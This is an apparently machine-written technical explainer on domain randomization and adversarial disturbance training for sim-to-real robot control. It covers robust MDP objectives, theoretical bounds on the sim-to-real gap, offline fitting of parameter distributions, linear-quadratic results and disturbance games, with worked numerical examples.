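# Domain randomization and adversarial disturbances in training robust policies

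## What a policy must cope with when its simulator is wrong

Domain randomization and adversarial training are two ways of training a robot's controller in simulation so that it still works on a real robot whose physics the simulator models inaccurately. The controller, called a policy, is a rule that takes in the robot's current state and outputs motor commands. It is now usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning finds this rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. This takes many trials, which are faster, cheaper and safer to run in simulation than on a real robot.

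Every simulator has errors, which *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces to physical effects that the software leaves out, badly estimated parameters and the time steps of numerical solvers. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy trained in one may send commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Training can make matters worse, because a learner rewarded for exploiting a simulator error will keep doing so.

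Domain randomization trains one policy in many simulators, each with its own friction, mass or delay. Adversarial training adds a second learner that is rewarded for making the policy fail. Engineers use both methods in place of solving a robust Markov decision process, which can be stated exactly but seldom solved for a real robot.

### A walker on the wrong floor

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes a legged robot trained to walk in a simulator that fixed the friction coefficient between feet and floor at 1.0. On a smooth, slippery floor in the real world, the robot fell in three of ten trials. A second policy, trained with the coefficient varied between 0.6 and 1.0, did not fall in any of its ten trials. These are small samples. If the two policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would land on the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten.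 In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) found a starker failure in simulation, where they could change one quantity and hold the rest fixed. They trained one-legged hoppers at a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 and tested each across a range of masses. Even a slightly different mass made a hopper fall over when it tried to move forward.

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor or a finite horizon. The walker's state is a list of joint angles and velocities, and its action is a set of motor torques. The reward might be the distance covered in one step, and a fall ends the episode. The transition probabilities give the next state from the current state and action, and the physical rule behind them is the dynamics. Write ξ for the quantities that set the dynamics, such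 as friction, mass and motor delay. The return of a policy π under ξ is then the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes ξ at one best guess, the nominal dynamics, and searches for the policy with the highest J under those dynamics. This search does not penalize a policy that fails at every other ξ.

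Zero-shot transfer means running the policy on the real robot with no further training. Experimenters use "sim-to-real gap" to mean the drop in performance from simulation to the real robot. Theorists define it more strictly, as how much less return the policy earns in the real world than the best policy for the real system would.

An engineer who distrusts the best guess of the dynamics can specify a set of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set U, under which the policy must perform well. For the walker, U might contain every friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.0. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes how to build such a set from data by including every table of transition probabilities within a margin of the observed frequencies. The robust MDP problem is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over U. It is often pictured as a game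 in which the designer commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the dynamics ξ from U. In the basic version, the opponent is a static adversary, which picks once before the run begins. A dynamic adversary may pick again at every step.

### Four ways to score a policy

The worst case is one way to weigh returns across different dynamics. Researchers use at least four objectives, and the best policy can differ between them. Let ρ be a probability distribution over ξ.

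- Average return: choose π to maximize E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from ρ.
- Worst-case return: choose π to maximize the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in U.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): choose π to maximize (1/ε) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to ε, where q(u) is the u-quantile of J(π, ξ) under ρ. This is the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases.
- Worst-case regret: choose π to minimize the maximum of Jbest(ξ) − J(π, ξ) over all ξ in U, where Jbest(ξ) is the highest return that any policy could reach at ξ.

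Rajeswaran and colleagues describe CVaR as a softer version of the max-min rule in robust control. CVaR equals the average return at ε = 1, and as ε shrinks it approaches the worst case among the dynamics that ρ covers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the walker meets a high-friction floor 90% of the time and a low-friction floor the other 10%. Policy A always strides as if friction were high. Policy B always shuffles carefully. Policy C takes a test step, senses how far its foot slides and chooses its gait to match. The best return any policy could reach is 100 on the high-friction floor and 60 on the low-friction floor.

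| Policy | High friction (0.9) | Low friction (0.1) | Average return | Worst case | CVaR, worst 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 85 | 60 | 82.5 | 60 | 72.5 | 15 |
| C | 95 | 55 | 91 | 55 | 75 | 5 |

The CVaR column averages the worst fifth of episodes. Half of these are the slippery-floor episodes, which make up a tenth of the total, and half are on the good floor, so A scores 50, midway between 0 and 100. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best policy's score on the same floor. A's regret is 0 at high friction and 60 at low friction, while C's is 5 on each.

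C is the best policy by average return, CVaR and regret, while B is the best by worst case. If C is removed, B is the best by worst case, CVaR and regret, but A has the higher average return, 90 against 82.5, although it earns nothing on the slippery floor. Earning zero in one episode out of ten lowers A's average by only ten points, which is less than B loses by shuffling on good floors.

The average also depends on a probability that the designer had to supply. If the probability of low friction is 0.05 instead of 0.1, A averages 95 and C averages 93, so A beats C. Between A and B, the average favors A whenever the probability of high friction is above 0.8. CVaR depends on the choice of ε, and B beats C when ε is below 15 percent but loses to it above that. The worst case needs no probabilities, but it depends entirely on what U contains. If U did not include the slippery floor, the worst-case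 criterion would also pick A.

C can exist only if the policy can use what happened earlier in the episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues, by contrast, gave their hoppers a policy that depends only on the current state and must do well without access to the mass. A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much memory can help. An agent repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions. One always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent is not told which is which. A policy without memory can guarantee no more than it would get by tossing a coin every time. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, observe the result, and choose the better action at every later visit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed returns are about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it.

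That advantage depends on the dynamics staying fixed. A dynamic adversary could make the floor slippery just after the test step, and then C's row in the table would no longer be correct.

### Two ways round the robust MDP

Engineers can't simply solve the robust MDP for a robot. The exact methods that Grand-Clément sets out assume finitely many states and actions. The simulated walker in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) moves only in a plane, and its state already has 17 continuous numbers. Dividing each into ten bands would give 10¹⁷ states. No one has a transition table for a robot either. A physics simulator returns the next state for one state and one action at a time, not a list of probabilities for all of them.

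The set U is also hard to specify and to compute with. An engineer can write down a range of friction coefficients, but can hardly list all the ways in which a worn sole, a flexing leg and a late motor signal might combine. Grand-Clément shows that, even with finitely many states and an explicit set, finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The problem is easier when the set is rectangular, meaning that the opponent can choose the worst case separately for each state, or for each state and action. A single unknown friction coefficient that governs every step does not give a rectangular set.

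Domain randomization avoids these problems by not optimizing for the worst case. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws ξ from ρ, runs the policy in a simulator with those settings, and adjusts the policy to raise its average return over many draws. This requires only a simulator with adjustable settings. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this as a family of MDPs, one for each ξ, with one sampled per episode. When the agent cannot see which MDP was sampled, the problem is a latent MDP.

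According to Muratore and colleagues, people usually vary the inertia and shape of bodies, friction and contact models, actuator delays, motor efficiency, sensor noise and, for robots with cameras, colours and lighting. They note that drawing ξ once per episode is the most common practice, though it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing it at every step would raise the variance sharply and can produce nonsensical simulations. In their example, if the sizes of stacked cubes change at every step while their positions stay fixed, the cubes either lose contact or pass into one another.

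*Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out that the method's effectiveness depends on the ranges the designer picks for ρ. Wider ranges cover larger errors, but they make the learning problem harder and can make the policy more conservative, as when B shuffles across a good floor. The work of estimating the average also grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Pinto and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that nobody can list every way in which a simulator and the world might differ. They treat the differences as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion, and an unmodelled load of two kilograms pulls on the torso with roughly 20 newtons. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), alternates between training a protagonist, which performs the task, and an adversary, which applies forces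 to chosen points on the robot, such as the walker's two feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's.

The adversary is in effect a learned substitute for the minimum over U. The designer no longer has to list parameters but must set how hard the adversary may push. At zero force the method reduces to ordinary training, and with too much force the protagonist can never do its task. The substitution also changes the problem, because the adversary can push differently at every step and so do things that no constant error in friction would. Its pushes are also limited in size and act at a few fixed points, so it may be unable to imitate some errors in the dynamics. Some later work uses the action-robust MDP, in which the adversary can only replace the agent's action or blend it with its own. *Taming the Adversary* notes that this restriction bounds the adversary's influence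 by construction but suits errors in the action better than lasting errors in the dynamics.

### Origins

Both methods are older than deep learning. The adversary comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that treats modelling error as a disturbance and designs the controller so that no disturbance can produce an error larger than a fixed multiple of its own size. Morimoto and Doya brought the idea to reinforcement learning with a learned "disturber" in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper that they expanded into a journal article in 2005. Their simulated pendulum learned to swing up at a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and it still managed at 3 kg and 0.3, where an ordinary learner failed. Under the training conditions, the ordinary learner needed fewer swings. Domain randomization grew out of the noise that roboticists added to simulators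 in the 1990s. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot with no simulated noise, with the noise they had measured on the robot, and with twice that much. They scored subjectively how well real behaviour matched simulated behaviour, and the measured level did best. For obstacle avoidance it averaged 8 out of 10, against 6.2 without noise and 6.8 with double. One controller from the noisiest simulator relied on the noise, and on the real robot it jittered from side to side and barely approached its target. Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) therefore told designers to vary the simulator's features at random from one trial to the next, and not only within a trial, so that no controller could depend on them. This is very nearly domain randomization as practised now. The deep-learning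 versions of the two methods appeared within about two years of one another. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained neural networks on ensembles of simulated hoppers in 2016, and Pinto and colleagues added the learned adversary in 2017. As examples of domain randomization, the review by Muratore and colleagues cites the synthetic hallways that Sadeghi and Levine generated for indoor drone flight in 2017 and the four-legged walking of Tan and colleagues in 2018.

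## Proofs about domain randomization

Domain randomization maximizes average return over many simulators, but a robot meets only one set of dynamics. The policy with the highest average may do badly there, as the walker that always strides does on a slippery floor. Theorists have therefore tried to bound how much return this policy can lose on the real system. Their bounds are reassuring for long episodes and a handful of simulators, but very weak for the wide, many-parameter ranges that roboticists use.

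### A simulator the agent cannot see

The distribution ρ is the engineer's prior over ξ, and training on hidden draws from it means solving a latent MDP. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses domain randomization as a latent MDP with ρ uniform over the simulators. The policy can base each action on the whole history of states and actions, because the best policy for a latent MDP generally needs that history.

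The history matters because it carries evidence about ξ. Suppose there are M simulators, and let Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) be the probability that simulator i moves from state s to state s′ after action a. After t steps, the probability that the agent is in simulator i is proportional to

ρᵢ × Pᵢ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × Pᵢ(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × … × Pᵢ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

These M weights, the current state and the step number contain all the information in the history that is relevant to later rewards. The best policy favours actions that work well in the more likely simulators. It may also give up some reward early on to learn which simulator it is in, as the walker does when it takes a test step. In a single known MDP, the policy has no need to learn this, so the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

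Engineers rarely compute the weights. Instead, they often train a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the episode from one step to the next and can learn to identify the simulator from that summary.

Grand-Clément's agent repeatedly chooses between the same two actions without knowing which one gives a reward. If its policy sees only the current state, its worst-case loss grows with the length of the episode. The two possibilities can be treated as two simulators. In an episode of N choices, a policy without memory that picks the first action with probability p collects an average reward of pN in one simulator and (1 − p)N in the other, so it loses at least N/2 in one of them. A policy with memory can limit its loss to 1, however long the episode is.

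Memory can never lower the best achievable average, because a policy with memory can ignore it. Memory helps most when different simulators require opposite actions, and little when one response is close to best in all of them.

### From the average to one real system

Chen and colleagues consider episodes of H steps with no discounting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than H. If ξ* stands for the real dynamics, the sim-to-real gap of a policy π is

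Gap(π) = Jbest(ξ*) − J(π, ξ*)

This is the policy's regret on the real system, measured against the best policy when ξ* is known. That standard is demanding because the randomized policy has to gather the information it needs during the episode.

The upper bounds all require that the real system is one of the simulators in the set, though which one is unknown, and that every simulator has a diameter of at most D. A diameter of at most D means that for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. A robot arm that can always return to its starting pose fits the diameter assumption well, but a walker that cannot get up after a fall violates it.

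The main step is a reduction lemma with a short proof. If some base policy loses at most C in each of the M simulators, then the randomized policy, meaning the one with the highest average return across them, loses at most M × C in any one simulator.

1. The base policy loses at most C in every simulator, so its average loss over the M simulators is at most C.
2. The randomized policy has the highest average return of all policies. The average of Jbest over the simulators is the same number whichever policy one runs, so the randomized policy also has the lowest average loss, which is therefore at most C.
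3. Its M separate losses add up to at most M × C.
4. No loss is negative, because no policy beats the best policy for a given simulator. No single loss can therefore exceed the total, M × C.

The real system is one of the M simulators, so its gap is at most M × C. A proof therefore only has to construct some policy with a small loss in every simulator, without working out what the randomized policy does, which is hard to describe.

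The same four steps prove two extensions. If ρ is not uniform, the bound for simulator i becomes C/ρᵢ, so the bound is tighter for simulators with more prior probability. If training stops at a policy whose average return is η below the best, the bound becomes M × (C + η).

### How the loss grows with the length of the episode

Using the lemma, Chen and colleagues prove three upper bounds and one lower bound. The table leaves out constant factors. S is the number of states, and ρ(near) is the probability that a randomly drawn simulator lies within a distance ε of the real environment.

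| Simulators | Bound on the gap | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, every pair distinguishable by δ | at most D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ | (log H)³ |
| Finite, no such condition | at most D √(M³ H log(MH)) | √H, up to a logarithm |
| Infinite, smooth near the real system | at most D √(d H log(H N)) / ρ(near) + Lε | about √H |
| Finite, hardest case for any policy | at least √(DMH) | √H |

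The condition in the first row requires that any two simulators have at least one state and action where their next-state probabilities differ by a total of δ or more. The base policy uses these differences to find the real system by elimination. It picks two remaining candidates, goes to the state and action where they differ most, tries that action many times and discards the candidate that fits the results worse. Because the real system is still unidentified, the policy gets to that state by running each candidate's best travel policy in turn for 2D steps. One of these travel policies is the right one, and a full round of 2MD steps succeeds at least half the time. After M − 1 eliminations, the policy acts optimally for the one remaining candidate until the episode ends.

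The search takes about D × M² steps, multiplied by the number of tries per test, and the lemma adds another factor of M. A longer episode hardly changes the number of steps, since H appears only in the logarithms needed to make a wrong elimination unlikely. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) later tightened the proof so that the bound grows with log H instead of (log H)³. The bound still has a factor of 1/δ⁴, which is 10,000 at δ = 0.1.

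Without the δ condition, two simulators may be so alike that no episode is long enough to tell them apart. The base policy for this case optimistically assumes that the robot is in the candidate simulator with the highest long-run average reward, and follows the best policy for that candidate. It keeps a running total of the difference between the candidate's predictions and what happens. While the total stays within the range that chance would explain, the robot earns nearly the predicted reward, so it matters little whether the candidate is the true simulator. Once the total leaves that range, the policy discards the candidate and moves to the next most promising one. The base policy's loss is on the order of D√(MH log(MH)), and the lemma multiplies it by M.

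If the loss grows as √H, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. The lower bound shows that no policy can guarantee a better rate in general, even if it uses its whole history. Chen and colleagues prove it with a problem in which one of M possible actions is slightly better in each simulator, so any policy must try many of them often enough to distinguish a real advantage from luck. The upper and lower bounds depend on H in the same way, but the upper bound grows as M^1.5 and the lower bound as M^0.5. The two theorems leave open whether the worst-case loss of randomized policies includes this extra factor of M.

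These rates describe long episodes, which may have to be very long. For example, with ten simulators, a diameter of 20 steps and the missing constant set to one, the second bound falls below H, the most that any policy can lose, only when an episode has more than about seven million steps. That is 40 hours of continuous running at 50 decisions a second.

The third row covers continuous parameters such as friction, where the chance of drawing exactly the real value is zero. Chen and colleagues add the smoothness condition that the trained policy's return differs between two simulators close to the real one by at most L times the distance between them. The eluder dimension d roughly measures how many surprising observations the candidates could still produce after the agent has seen some data. N is the number of representative candidates needed to approximate all the others closely. The printed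 proof uses the real system's best return where it should use each simulator's own best return. The bound therefore also requires the best return to vary smoothly near the real system, which would add another multiple of ε.

### Cases in which the loss is proportional to H

Chen and colleagues also give two examples in which the conditions fail and the randomized policy loses a fixed share of the possible reward, however long the episode is.

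In the first, the agent starts in front of M doors and may choose only once. One door leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the others lead to states that give no reward. Each simulator puts the reward behind a different door. The agent can't tell which simulator it is in before choosing and can't undo a mistake afterwards, so it can only guess. With ten doors, it guesses wrong nine times out of ten and gets no reward. Memory doesn't help because the diameter is infinite. Robots face the same difficulty when the first informative event is a fall that breaks them.

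In the second example every action is reversible, but the real system is rare within the training set. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives between 0 and 0.25 in every simulator but one, where it gives 1. The construction uses 4H + 5 simulators, so an episode of 100 steps has 405 of them. Trying the risky action once loses at least 0.25 in each of 404 simulators, or at least 101 in total. In the remaining simulator it can gain at most 0.5 a step for 100 steps, or 50. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the risky action. If the real system is the exception, that policy loses 50 of a possible 100 and never sees any sign of the loss.

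Suppose instead that the set held 50 simulators of the same kind, with noise-free payoffs. One try would lower the total payoff by at most 24.5, and the best average policy would make it. The policy would find the better action at the first step, and its gap on the rare system would be zero. In this example, enlarging the set of simulators is enough to keep the best average policy from exploring.

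### The cost of wide ranges

An engineer who is unsure of the real parameters will want wide ranges, because the guarantee doesn't hold if the range leaves out the true values. But the third bound divides by ρ(near), so it gets looser as the range widens.

Suppose an engineer randomizes ten independent parameters, each uniformly over its own range, and counts a simulator as near the real one if every parameter lies inside a band covering a tenth of its range. Then ρ(near) is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the engineer doubles all ten ranges and the bands keep their old width, ρ(near) falls by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the first term of the bound rises by at least that factor. Since that term grows as √H, an episode would have to be about a million times longer to bring the guaranteed loss per step back to its earlier value.

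Even before the doubling, the bound guarantees nothing for any robot. With the other factors set to one, its first term is 10¹⁰√H, which is less than H only if an episode has more than 10²⁰ steps.

This does not prove that a policy trained on the doubled ranges does 1,024 times worse, or worse at all. The last step of the lemma divides by ρ(near) because all of the policy's average loss could fall on the few simulators near the real one, as it did in the example with the risky action. If a policy loses about the same amount in every simulator, its loss on the real system is close to the average, C, however wide the ranges are. The theorem does not show which case applies, so engineers have to find out by experiment how much wide ranges hurt in practice.

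### Fitting the distribution to logged data

The obvious way to raise ρ(near) is to use data from the real system. Offline domain randomization takes a fixed log of the robot's past states, actions and next states, and fits ρ to it before training starts. Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which ρ is a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The fit chooses the μ and Σ that maximize

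Σₙ log E[ P_ξ(s′ₙ | sₙ, aₙ) ], with ξ drawn from ρ

The sum runs over the logged transitions, and each term is large when simulators drawn from ρ often reproduce the corresponding transition.

They prove two results about how the fitted distribution behaves as the log grows. In both, the true distribution has mean ξ* and zero covariance. The first result is that the probability of the fit being further than any fixed distance from the truth goes to zero. The second is that the fit converges to the truth with probability one, provided the log-likelihood varies at a bounded rate with μ and Σ. With unlimited data from one unchanging robot, the randomization therefore disappears and the trainer ends up with a single correct simulator. With a large enough finite log, the fit puts more than half of its probability within any chosen distance of ξ*.

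This can be combined with the reduction lemma. With 100 simulators, a uniform distribution gives the bound 100 × C, while a fitted distribution that puts at least half of its probability on the real simulator gives 2 × C. The consistency theorems do not give the number of transitions needed to fit such a distribution.

The results depend on several conditions, some of which Fickinger and colleagues relax. The first result holds even if the transitions are not independent, provided that the process that generated them is stationary and ergodic, so that one long log is representative. Simulated transitions must have a bounded probability density, which excludes simulators with no noise. Fickinger and colleagues argue that abrupt contacts are less of a problem than they seem, because the transition probabilities have to vary smoothly with parameters such as friction, and they usually do even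 where the motion itself is not smooth.

The condition that matters most to an engineer is identifiability, which requires the log to contain states and actions that reveal ξ. If a walker's log covers only gentle steps on which its feet never slid, every friction coefficient high enough to prevent sliding explains the log equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit then converges to the set of distributions that match the data equally well, with no guarantee of which one it selects. That set could include a narrow distribution around a coefficient of 1.0 when the true value is 0.6. Training on that distribution would exclude the slippery floors that a hand-picked range might have included.

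### Linear systems

Control engineers have a simpler setting in which they can prove more, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The next state is a linear function of the current state x and the input u, plus random noise:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

The cost is the sum of squared state deviations and squared inputs. In the randomized version, the matrices A and B are drawn from a distribution, and the goal is to find the one fixed gain K, applied as u = −Kx, that has the lowest average cost. States and inputs are continuous, and the controller has no memory.

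The cost is infinite if K fails to stabilize the system, so the average is infinite if K leaves any positive share of the sampled systems unstable. This differs from the walker, which could have the best average return while earning nothing on a tenth of its floors. Sometimes no fixed gain can stabilize every sampled system. For example, a single state with A = 1.5 grows by half at every step without control, and stability requires 1.5 − BK to lie between −1 and 1. If B ranges from 1 to 4, any K between 0.5 and 0.625 works. If B ranges from 1 to 6, K would have to be above 0.5 and below 0.42, which is impossible. A controller with memory could apply a small input, estimate B from the response and then choose a suitable gain.

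Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study how well the randomized controller does when the engineer has to estimate A and B from data. They measure its excess cost, which is its cost minus the lowest possible cost for the true system. With a suitable sampling distribution, the excess cost shrinks at the best possible rate as the data grow. Certainty equivalence, which designs the controller as if the estimates were exact, has the same rate, so the result shows that randomization is as good as the simplest alternative when data are plentiful, but not that it is better. When data are scarce, robust control, which designs for the worst case, does better than randomization because it can stabilize the system from coarse estimates, although it may be overly cautious.

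Two papers from 2026 address a different problem, whether an algorithm can find the best randomized controller. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, study an algorithm similar to what roboticists use. At each step it draws a fresh batch of systems, averages the gradients of their costs and adjusts K. The problem is not convex, so the algorithm might settle on a poor controller, and a noisy step might push K to a value that makes some system unstable. They prove that with large enough batches the algorithm approaches the global optimum at a geometric rate. In their experiments, drawing new systems at every step gave better and less variable controllers than keeping one fixed sample, for the same amount of computing.

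Their proof needs a starting controller that already stabilizes every system in the set and is fairly close to the best one. It also needs the set to be extremely small. The noise and cost weights must be at least one in every direction, and the diameter of the set (the distance between its two most different systems) must be no more than 1/(50,000 J⁶), or less if the matrices are large. Each system has a lowest attainable cost, and J is the highest of these. J cannot be smaller than the number of state variables, so for a cart balancing a pole, which has four, the diameter would have to be less than five billionths. This condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but the proof does not cover the ranges that engineers use.

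*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyses another algorithm, for a fixed sample of systems. Each iteration keeps all the systems stable and lowers their average cost. Some subsequence of the controllers converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the average cost with respect to K is zero. The proof of global convergence, again at a geometric rate, also assumes gradient dominance, which means that a small gradient implies a near-optimal cost.

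### Assumptions that fail on robots

Chen and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, but real motors take a continuous range of commands. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, raise this point about their own cart and pole, whose motor accepts any voltage from −10 to 10. They write that all the gap bounds they know of require at least a finite action space. The linear-quadratic results are an exception, but they cover only linear systems. For the theorems of Chen and colleagues, dividing the voltage into a fine grid would be a reasonable fix, because the number of actions does not appear in the upper bounds. A grid over the states is more of a problem, because the diameter counts the steps needed to reach an exact state, which gets harder as the grid gets finer.

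The theorems also assume an optimizer that finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies with memory, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee. By the extended lemma, a policy whose average return falls η short of the highest may lose an extra M × η on the real system. With 100 simulators, a shortfall of 1 percent of H makes this extra loss as large as H, so the guarantee is empty.

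The hardest assumption to defend is that the real system belongs to the set. Muratore and colleagues attribute part of simulator error to physical effects that the software omits, and no setting of ξ can restore them. Real dynamics also change during a run as motors heat up and soles wear, but a latent MDP holds ξ fixed throughout each episode.

Fickinger and colleagues bound the policy's gap when the real system lies outside the set. In that case, the fitted distribution converges to whichever available one best explains the data, and the policy's gap on the real system is at most its gap in the training model plus 4H²Δ. Here Δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real next-state probabilities and those of the training model, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Their training model averages the transition probabilities over ρ, which amounts to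 redrawing ξ at every step. It matches the usual practice of one draw per episode only when ρ is narrow. For an episode of H = 1,000 steps, the added term is below H only if Δ is under 1 in 4,000. If neither the robot nor the model has any noise, a model that misplaces a foot by a millimetre at one step gives Δ = 1.

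## Proofs about when a disturbance game solves the robust MDP

Adversarial training, the alternative to domain randomization, assumes that the policy that does best against the adversary's disturbances also has the highest worst-case return over the dynamics the designer cares about. For finite problems, theorists know that this holds under three conditions. The adversary's moves must produce exactly the intended dynamics, the worst case must be free to differ from state to state, and each player must know as much about the other as the robust MDP assumes. A robot with an unknown but constant mass fails the second condition, and the game then gives at best a lower bound on the robot's return.

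### The uncertainty set behind a disturbance

Suppose a policy pushes a simulated cart of 1 kg with a force of 6 newtons, so that it accelerates at 6 m/s². An adversary that may add up to 2 newtons in either direction can make the acceleration anything from 4 to 8 m/s², and so decides which of a range of next states the cart reaches. In general, write b for the adversary's move, B for the set of moves open to it, and P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability of reaching s′. The transition laws that the adversary can produce in state s after action a are

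U(s, a) = { P(· | s, a, b) : b in B }

Because the adversary moves at every step, it can use one transition law in one state and an unrelated one in the next. All the possible combinations of these laws form an uncertainty set, which the designer fixes by choosing B, usually without writing the set down.

A policy that is best in the game also solves the designer's robust MDP under these conditions:

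- The adversary's moves produce the laws in the designer's set, with none missing and none added.
- The designer's set is rectangular.
- The set is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge. An adversary that may use any force below 5 newtons, but not 5 itself, always has a slightly worse move in reserve, so there may be no worst case. If the players move at the same time, the set must also be convex, so that it contains every average of two of its laws. An adversary that may choose its moves at random meets this condition automatically.
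- The adversary knows as much about the agent's action as the robust MDP assumes, and the agent has no more memory than the proof allows.

The proofs in Grand-Clément's notes also assume finitely many states and actions, and most of them assume a discount factor below 1. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) drops the discount and maximizes the long-run average reward per step, a natural measure for a robot that walks all day. If the adversary sees the action, some policy without memory or randomness is still optimal. If the players move at the same time, there may be no optimal policy, and if there is one, it may have to change its behaviour over time.

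### Whether the adversary sees the action

In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses a law separately for each state and action. This matches a game of alternating turns, like chess. As Grand-Clément and colleagues describe it, the game has two kinds of position. At a state s the agent picks an action, and at a pair (s, a) the adversary picks a law from U(s, a). Let V(s) be the highest return that the agent can guarantee from s. Then

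V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of E( r + γ V(s′) ) ]

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state but makes one choice for all the actions there. This matches a game in which both players move at once. The adversary picks b without seeing a, and that one b fixes what every action would have done. Write U(s) for the set of tables that list one law per action, and x(a) for the probability with which the agent takes action a:

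V(s) = max over x of [ min over P in U(s) of Σₐ x(a) E( r + γ V(s′) | a ) ]

RARL's adversary chooses its disturbance from the state alone, so RARL is a game of the second kind. The action-robust MDP is a special case in which the rule for replacing or blending the agent's action determines the uncertainty set.

Both equations also give an algorithm, called robust value iteration, which starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 22 rounds cut it to less than a tenth of its initial value. The first equation takes less computation because it requires only one minimization per action, while the second requires solving a small game in every state.

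### Four answers to one problem

Grand-Clément's example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, which showed the value of memory, also shows how much the information matters. The problem has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and action 2 leads there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the agent moves to the bad state. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, leaving the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. The notes do not specify a discount factor, so the returns below use 0.9.

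An agent that knows whether p is 0 or 1 always reaches the good state and collects 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.74.

If the adversary sees the action before it sets p, it sends the agent to the bad state every time, and the return is 0. Memory does not help, because there is no pattern to learn. This adversary effectively adds a law under which both actions lead to the bad state to the problem's uncertainty set.

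If the adversary must choose p at the same time as the agent chooses its action, the agent can choose by a coin toss and reach the good state half the time, whatever p is. Its value satisfies V = 0.45 + 0.81 V, so V = 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.37. Any other fixed odds do worse, because the adversary can choose the p that is worse for the likelier action.

Finally, let p be 0 or 1, unknown but fixed for the whole run. Memory helps in this case. Making the first choice by coin toss contributes 0.45 on average, and perfect play from the third step onwards contributes 0.81 × 4.74 = 3.84, for a total of 4.29. No policy can guarantee more, because whatever odds it uses for its first choice, its chance of success is at most one half for one of the two values of p, and it cannot improve on perfect play afterwards.

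| How p is set | What the agent can do | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| At each visit, after the agent's action | anything | 0 |
| At each visit, at the same time as the action | toss a coin | 2.37 |
| Once, at 0 or 1, and hidden | toss a coin, no memory | 2.37 |
| Once, at 0 or 1, and hidden | remember what happened | 4.29 |
| Once, at 0 or 1, and known | pick the right action | 4.74 |

A policy trained against either adversary at the top of the table will get at least the guaranteed return if p never changes. But a better-informed policy could have achieved about 1.9 more than the guarantee in one case and 4.3 more in the other.

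### Committing first

If the adversary in a robust MDP chose its dynamics first, the agent could tailor its policy to them, so it would do at least as well as when it chooses first. Strong duality holds when both orders give the same value.

In the three-state problem, suppose the adversary can pick any p from 0 to 1. If it commits first, its best choice is p = 0.5, which makes the two actions identical, so every policy gets 2.37. An agent that commits first can guarantee the same 2.37 by choosing between the actions with equal probability, so duality holds. If p can only be 0 or 1, the agent gets 4.74 when the adversary commits first, but a memoryless agent that commits first still gets only 2.37. This gap arises because the adversary can no longer choose a value between 0 and 1.

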